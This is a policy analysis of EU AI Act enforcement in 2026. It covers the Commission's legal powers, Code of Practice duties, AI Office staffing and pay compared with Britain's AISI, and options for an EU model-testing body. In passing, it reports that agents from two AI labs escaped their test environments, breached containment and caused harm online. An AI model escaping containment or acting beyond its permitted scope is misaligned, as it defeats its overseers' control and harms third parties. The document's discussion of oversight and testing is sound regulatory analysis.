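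In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covered the escapes. Lawyers pointed to another clause, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the rules do not apply at this stage and argued that this left Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report.

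Regnier replied for the Commission that it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* put it more narrowly, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

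However, the exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs, so the text offers little support for the official's reading. The Commission could make a better argument from Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 covers only models that meet the Act's definition, which excludes models still in development.

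The exemption has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but it does not seem to cover the two companies' agents, even though they were loose on the internet. The Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to attack anyone.

The dates may matter more than any of these arguments, because the exemption ends when a company places a model on the market. A model already on sale in the EU when it escaped would not be exempt. The models that reached the internet in Anthropic's tests included Mythos 5, which went to a few American partners in June. Before it can fine anyone, the Commission may have to decide whether that release put Mythos 5 on the EU market.

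Even if the Commission's reading of the Act were fully accepted, it would change little for pre-deployment testing. Under that reading, the Act applies to a model once it has escaped and done harm in Europe, whereas AISI sees some models before that could happen.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign when the Code came out.

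That chapter commits companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. This doesn't apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work. The company must also write a report on the model's risks and safeguards and normally give it to the AI Office by the time of release.

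The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Code, outsiders can examine a model before European customers get it. But the company chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office receives a report rather than access to the model. Officials who doubt the report have to use Articles 91 and 92, usually after the model is already on sale.

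The Commission has also tried to influence outside testing through guidance. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the requests for information came with guidance on how companies should arrange external evaluations. She said these evaluations need expertise and enough time because models have become harder to assess. The guidance has no legal force, but it shows companies what the AI Office expects. A company that gave its evaluators less than a week, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would need to explain why.

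### The powers in use, August to December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests in late August, about four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Virkkunen, around 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and around 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers it had already been in close dialogue with, so early cooperation may spare a company a formal request.

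Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the safety requests covered three topics. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these were external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The inquiry into the escaped agents began in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The scientific panel then helped write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security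 practices.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company had received two requests by early December, presumably one in August and one in October. The Commission has not published the replies or said whether the requests were simple or made by formal decision.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but it would not give the Commission any new right to examine a model, since the July regulation already allows it to examine models before proceedings begin.

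Neither the Commission nor the press has reported an Article 92 evaluation or an alert from the scientific panel. In the case of the escaped agents, the Commission had only just become able to justify an evaluation on the first ground, because it received the answers on 24 November and first had to decide whether they were sufficient. The second ground was available earlier, but the Commission may have thought it unwise to test its widest power in the case where its jurisdiction was most in doubt.

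### A legal right compared with goodwill

The law's clearest advantage is that it applies even to companies that do not want to cooperate. The Commission could question Chinese companies with which it had no working relationship. Providers that answer must do so fully and correctly or risk a fine. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the Commission can demand a change or a recall, whereas AISI can only recommend one.

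The October inquiry is a small example of why this power is useful. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to disclose about the escapes, and the AI Office could insist on more. Regnier claims that the Act has already forced providers to hand over information, but he gave AFP no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the providers shared anything they would have withheld if asked informally.

Voluntary cooperation has so far been better than legal powers at producing early and repeated testing. Article 92 would be poorly suited to repeated rounds of attack and repair like those between AISI and OpenAI in 2025, because the Commission must consult the member states before each request and state a purpose and a deadline in it. Engineers would probably also be more guarded with testers who were collecting evidence against their employer.

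A company may also give access voluntarily because it knows that the Commission could demand it. This would be the law's most useful effect, but it is hard to detect. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public soon after the powers took effect, but American clearance explains the timing at least as well. A better test would be whether companies begin to offer the AI Office unreleased models, which they are not required to do.

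The American government could also block access that the EU has a legal right to demand. An EU official admitted to AFP that the difficulties over access to Mythos, which followed the American export order, could arise again. If Washington forbade a company to share a model abroad and the Commission ordered it to give access, the company would have two incompatible legal duties. Access to source code and weights, the deepest access in the July regulation, would be the most vulnerable, because sending them out of the United States is an export in the ordinary sense, while the American government's authority over remote use is disputed. Anthropic obeyed the American order in June even though it publicly objected.

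## Whether an EU body could earn access as Britain did

The Commission needs skilled staff to make use of its right to examine models. When its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By then the Commission had also hired outside evaluators, advertised for more staff and announced a European testing body for 2027. Britain's technology department had only one frontier AI researcher when the companies promised it access in 2023, so the EU's small numbers don't rule out a similar result. But the EU's pay and hiring rules make Britain's growth harder to repeat, and EU testers would work for a regulator or alongside one.

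### Staff, pay and equipment

In June the Commission's Henna Virkkunen gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure. She said the AI Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The British technology department's annual report put AISI's technical staff at more than 100 (DSIT, 2026). These categories are close enough to compare, and AISI has between two and a half and five times as many technical staff as the safety unit, depending on how many of the 40 are technical. The gap in staff available for testing is probably wider, because the safety unit also has to supervise companies.

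| | EU AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit | More than 100 |
| All staff | About 145 (August 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Funding | €46.5 million to start with | £100 million to start with, now £66 million a year |
| Basic starting pay for specialists | €53,400 to €77,300 a year | £65,000 to £145,000 a year (about €74,200 to €165,500) |
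| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any, for technical posts |

The other rows are harder to compare. The AI Office also funds research and supports the use of AI, so its total staff doesn't show how much testing it can do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, compares the two starting budgets, and AISI's was about two and a half times as large. But the AI Office's budget had to cover well over 100 responsibilities, and neither figure is annual.

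The AI Office is growing. In late 2024 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, with some 30 working on the AI Act. AP's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) said that the department that houses the office expected about 40 contract posts for enforcement during 2027, if the budget allows. The two figures may overlap. Only one of the four types of post in the Commission's call is for technology specialists, and the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an AI researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

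Years of experience largely determine what those specialists earn. Under the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), a graduate specialist hired as EU contract staff starts at grade 13 with less than five years' experience, grade 14 with five to 17 years, and grade 16 with 17 years or more. The pay table in *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of the ITER fusion reactor, gives basic monthly salaries of €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445 for those grades.

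AISI has more freedom over pay. Its job advert *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* offers up to £145,000, of which £76,475 is base salary and £68,525 is a "technical allowance". The allowance lets AISI pay for a scarce skill without changing the civil service scale. At the exchange rates in Transformer's article, AISI's lowest technical salary is about 1.4 times the EU's lowest starting salary, and its highest is about 2.1 times the EU's highest.

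Family allowances narrow the gap. A grade 14 specialist with two children would receive about €77,200 a year instead of €60,400, and Transformer notes that EU staff pay little tax. For a mid-career engineer with a family, Brussels may not be much worse than London. A young researcher who has spent three years at a leading AI company fares worst under the rules, because they would start at grade 13.

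EU institutions can pay more than AISI's highest technical salary. Grade 12 on the officials' scale, which EUR-Lex publishes, starts at €14,604 a month, or about €175,200 a year. The same scale applies to temporary staff, so the Commission could offer a handful of senior scientists competitive pay without a new law, but it would have to give them grades that usually go to people with long careers.

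Nationality is a harder limit. Applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and accept a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years at most. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), another vacancy notice, refers to a list of under-represented member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that people in it often preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. AISI hires people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas, though its usual security clearance requires two years' residence in Britain.

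The EU was also slow to find scientific leaders. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the Commission to copy the British and American institutes, which had from the start sought people with experience at frontier companies. But the post of head of the safety unit stayed vacant for about 18 months, until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy and that the office still had no lead scientific adviser. A policy specialist can run such a unit well, but AISI paired its director with a chief scientist whom the companies already knew.

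AISI's lead isn't permanent either. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, who led much of its research, as former staff. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025.

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle for an EU body than skilled staff. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but this helps little with closed models, where a tester mainly needs money for many long attempts. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises AISI's warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do. But an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network cost AISI $168, and at that rate a hundred attempts would cost about $16,800, which an EU body could afford. It would first need the simulated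 network and people who could tell a real result from a faulty test.

The EU has made less progress on secure facilities. ENISA's planned testing platform is meant for defenders rather than for evaluating risks. The Commission awarded a €1.5 million contract for a *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2025). The 2027 job call seeks experts in protecting model weights, whom the AI Office will need if it ever uses its right to inspect a company's weights. AISI's accident in July 2026 shows that even a well-funded institute can get containment wrong.

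### What a company tells its supervisor

The objection to a legal duty in Britain, that engineers would tell a regulator less than they tell AISI, is stronger in the EU, where the Commission can already fine companies. If an engineer suspects that her company's filter misses dangerous requests in one language and tells the AI Office, her message could become evidence against the company. The law punishes incomplete answers to the Commission's questions, but an outsider would not know to ask about that language.

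The British government relies on this difference. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that AISI's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". Anthropic gave AISI a list of known weaknesses in 2025, whereas the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their escaped agents insufficient. The comparison isn't a fair test, because AISI was helping to improve a product while the AI Office was asking about accidents that somebody might be blamed for.

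Aviation offers cleaner evidence. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, invited them to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots distrusted the scheme even though the FAA promised them some immunity. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and removing the names. NASA still does this, and the FAA promises not to use the reports for punishment except in cases of accidents and crimes.

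Companies in other industries, however, do confide in bodies that can rule against them. The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies on how to design their trials, then assesses the same drugs for approval. Companies ask for the advice because they cannot sell a medicine without approval, and a badly designed trial could delay it by years. But an adviser may be reluctant to reject a plan they helped write. In 2019, after an inquiry, the European Ombudsman asked the agency to separate, as far as possible, the experts who advise a company from those who later assess its drug.

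American law lets a bank show its supervisor confidential legal advice without losing the right to keep it from opponents in court. The Commission itself gets companies to confess to price fixing, because the first member of a cartel to report it can escape the fine entirely. In each of these examples, the company either needs the regulator's approval or knows in advance what the regulator will do with its information.

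The AI Act does not require approval before release, so an AI developer gains less than a drug company does from raising its doubts early. The Commission could still reduce the risk of being candid, for instance by promising not to fine a company for a weakness that the company reports and repairs within a fixed time, with exceptions for serious incidents. The Act already requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine, but this is much weaker than a promise not to impose one.

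*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official saying that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. The Office's first formal requests fit that approach, since those about copyright went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But in informal talks, a regulator learns only what a company is willing to share.

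### Five designs

The EU could place its testers in the AI Office, in ENISA, in a new institute or in national bodies, or it could hire outside testers. The table compares these five options on what a company would want from a tester and on how far the US government could stop the work.

| Design | Skill | Security | Usefulness to companies | Separation from enforcement | Exposure to American control |
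|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the AI Office | Small team on EU pay scales | Little public evidence | Limited while findings can become evidence | None planned | High, and fines may provoke Washington |
| Larger ENISA | Strong in cyber defence, little record in testing models | Platform due by the end of 2026 | High for repairing software flaws | Partial | High, but it has obtained models |
| Separate institute | Could be high if it sets its own pay | Would have to build it | Potentially high | Depends on its founding rules | High |
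| National network | Uneven between countries | Strongest at cyber security agencies | High for one partner, low if many ask | Mostly good | High, but each government can lobby |
| Hired evaluators | Available now | Varies by firm | Some already test for companies | Weak, since they report to the AI Office | Depends on where they are based |

**A unit in the AI Office** is the quickest to build, because the safety unit already exists. It could also use the widest powers, since evaluators under Article 92 can ask for everything a company's own employees can see. But under the Commission's job call, the same technology specialists would run model evaluations and investigate infringements in teams with lawyers. An engineer who spoke frankly to a tester might later find the same person preparing a case against her company. The AI Office already keeps AI safety and legal compliance in separate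 units, so it could write rules on what information passes between them, but a company would still have to trust one part of the Commission to keep secrets from another.

**ENISA**'s advantage is that OpenAI and Anthropic have already given it models. It cannot fine them, and it can help get the flaws their models find repaired. But ENISA also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so developers might want to know what it passes on. It works on cyber security, and extending that work to biological weapons or loss of control would mean building a different agency. The Next Web doubted that an agency of its size could easily test two frontier models and produce findings that regulators can use. A larger ENISA would use frontier models well, and with a few dozen specialists it could become good at evaluating their hacking skills.

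A separate institute without enforcement powers would most resemble AISI, and the Commission is partly moving this way. It plans a tender for a European capacity to evaluate AI models, mainly for cyber security, that should start work in 2027. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) quotes the Commission's concern that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), the new body would support both independent evaluations before release and the AI Office's regulatory work.

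ECO adds that the body would help companies comply with the AI Act. Those tasks conflict unless the founding rules limit what the body tells the AI Office. If a company lets the body test an unreleased model and the results go straight to the enforcement team, the company's lawyers will treat the body as they would the regulator.

A new EU agency would not automatically escape the Commission's pay scales either. Fusion for Energy and the European Defence Agency both need scarce engineers, yet they publish essentially the same contract grades as the Commission. A tender could avoid this, because the winner could be a university, a non-profit or a group of them that sets its own salaries and hires Americans or Britons. The Commission has not published the tender's budget. The €200 million that InfoCom mentions is for European AI tools in cyber security more broadly.

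Timing is another limit. Britain took about 18 months from announcing its taskforce in April 2023 to testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. If the EU body opened in mid-2027 and took as long, it would start testing unreleased models around the end of 2028.

**A network of national bodies** would use institutes that already exist or soon will. France's INESIA, launched in early 2025, coordinates French organisations including the cyber security agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria. Germany has the BSI, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the government has decided to add an AI security institute to analyse advanced models and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. The industry association Bitkom wants the new institute to follow the British model as closely as possible, with salaries outside the public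 pay scales and top-level political support.

A national institute can adjust pay faster than the EU can, and it has no power to fine a model developer under the AI Act. Its government can also lobby Washington directly, as Narayan did for Britain in October. But a developer that finds it worthwhile to work with one foreign tester may not want to work with five. Each additional copy of a helpful-only model, or login to one, adds a risk of leaks, and the institutes would compete for the same few specialists.

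National governments have been slow in related work. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcing the AI Act, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Those authorities supervise AI products rather than test frontier models, so the delay is only weak evidence of how a testing network might perform. A network would work better if its members chose one of them, perhaps the German institute, to deal with each developer and share the results with the others.

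**Hired evaluators** are the option the EU has already used. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender that the Commission put out in 2025. Five of the tender's six parts cover particular risks, from chemical and biological weapons to harmful manipulation. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a LessWrong post, values the part on cyber attacks at €2 million. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit, won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium promises the AI Office benchmarks, assessments of frontier models and descriptions of how attacks might work.

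SecureBio, a member of the group, also develops biological tests for CAISI, the American government's testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). The AI Office thus obtained, for less than €2 million, some of the expertise that the American government relies on, without having to persuade anyone to move to Brussels or learn a second EU language.

Hiring contractors does not solve the problem of trust. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, covers help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks, tasks that can end in an order to restrict a model. Another member of the consortium, SaferAI, also campaigns on policy. It was among the organisations that urged the Commission to use its enforcement powers "actively and early", as SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares. SaferAI may be an excellent tester, but a developer's lawyers would notice its campaigning.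 The AI Office also loses much of what a contractor's staff learned when the contract ends, unless its own staff can understand and reuse the tests.

American contractors have an unusual advantage because the June directive cut off foreign nationals. An American working for SecureBio could probably have kept testing a model that a French official in Brussels could not open, and the AI Office would have received a report without using the model itself. Washington could forbid that too, but it would have to restrict what Americans may write about a model, which is a larger step than blocking foreign users.

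Of the five, a separate institute with its own pay rules has the best chance of winning the kind of access AISI had in 2025, provided its rules keep companies' secrets from the enforcement teams. The AI Office would still need a smaller technical team of its own to judge the institute's reports and to use Article 92 when a company refuses to cooperate. Until the institute opens, contractors and the national bodies can do much of the work.

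### The argument for building, and the objections

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on developers' claims. It cites ENISA, which spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in Project Glasswing. CEPS writes that if the EU has to ask permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, it is merely queuing for access.

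The argument is right about dependence on developers' claims, but technical skill alone would not end the wait for access. ENISA needed the company's consent and, from June, Washington's, and an excellent team in Brussels would have needed them too. Once the model arrived, such a team could have asked for the configurations that matter and published its results. That would have been useful in Europe in 2026, when much of the public evidence came from AISI.

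A more practical objection is that specialists are scarce. An EU institute that hired 100 of them quickly would take some from INESIA, European AI companies or AISI, so Europe would gain fewer than 100 testers. But a new institute would also train people. AISI's early recruits were mostly experienced, and younger researchers could later learn to test frontier models there. Using contractors would avoid some of this competition, since one specialist can work for several clients.

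The US government can refuse access whatever the EU builds, and EU enforcement may make a refusal more likely. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat supervision of the companies as an attack on American commercial interests. AISI faces less of this risk because it doesn't fine anyone, which is a second reason to keep European testers separate from those who issue penalties. The Commission's plan in case foreign suppliers cut off access includes possible joint purchasing, according to Ngày Nay's *EU tăng cường tự chủ an ninh mạng bằng AI*. Joint purchasing might get better terms from a willing company, but it wouldn't help against an export ban.

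Washington does not control access to every model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it with white-box methods, without asking a developer or a government. CEPS cites a 2026 index from Stanford in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular ranking, and it expects open models to catch up with closed ones in about six months. That ranking is based on users' preferences, which are a poor measure of hacking skill, so the gap in hacking skill may be wider. Still, many open models come from Chinese companies, and CEPS cites security tests in which one of them, DeepSeek R1, was easy to jailbreak. An EU team could start testing such models now, and its findings would matter to European companies that use them.

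The last objection is that the Commission's legal powers may suffice without a famous institute. This is partly true, because a legal order does not depend on the company's good opinion. But whoever writes the order needs the technical skill to ask for the right access. If the Commission asks only for the commercial version of a model, the filters will hide what the model can do. If it accepts a small testing budget, it may find nothing, and the company will cite the result as evidence of safety even though the test was too weak to show it. A weak government-funded test can therefore do more harm than no test.

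Technical skill and legal power would strengthen each other. Skilled staff would know that a helpful-only version of a model exists, what the company's own employees can do with it, and which gaps in a summary look deliberate. By asking about these things, they would make the legal power more threatening, which would give companies a reason to settle matters informally before a formal order arrived.

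Access to models can also help attract staff. AISI's careers page lists access to unreleased models among the benefits of working there, and researchers who want to study the internal states of a closed model can seldom do so outside the company that made it. The EU's July regulation provides for that depth of access. If the AI Office could tell recruits that they would study the internal states of GPT-6 Astra, some might accept a lower salary. But Article 92 permits access for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose, so the Commission could not promise them open-ended research.

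The two can also work against each other. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, which is an argument for using the powers early. But if a regulator begins with fines, companies will be more careful about what they put in writing, and its testers will learn less from them. Companies may stop worrying about a regulator that avoids fines to stay on good terms. No Article 92 evaluation is on the public record, so there is no case yet that shows the two combined. The nearest example is CAISI, which has no power to fine but belongs to a government that can halt a company's exports. It got early access and companies' trust at the same time.

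### Doing without early access

EU officials are seeking the kind of access AISI has, while some people in Britain want AISI to depend on that access less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the September interruption showed how fragile early access is, and that AISI has other things to offer. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, with Inspect, its open-source testing software, as the common standard. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and similar bodies, could then approve firms for work on critical infrastructure. They also want AISI to lead research on verification, meaning ways to check that companies or countries keep to agreements about AI, and on tracing what AI agents do and on whose behalf. Because AISI belongs to neither the United States nor China, they think it could be an honest broker in this work.

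None of this needs a developer's consent, so Washington could not suspend it with a request. It would also leave AISI with staff, software and a reputation during the next interruption. But if AISI helped British firms win business and also set the standards they had to meet, it would have an interest in their success. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against stretching AISI's technical staff too thinly. Research on verification also does not find flaws in a new model before its release, which is the part of AISI's work that developers have been willing to act on.

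For the EU, the proposal suggests building a testing record before asking for access. A new institute can become good at testing without Anthropic's permission. It can use Inspect, which is free, to test open models and closed ones already on sale, and publish what it finds. AISI did the same in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly still not given it an unreleased model. Within a year both had done so. An EU institute with a similar record could cite it when asking those companies for their next models, although by then they might have to check with the US government before answering.
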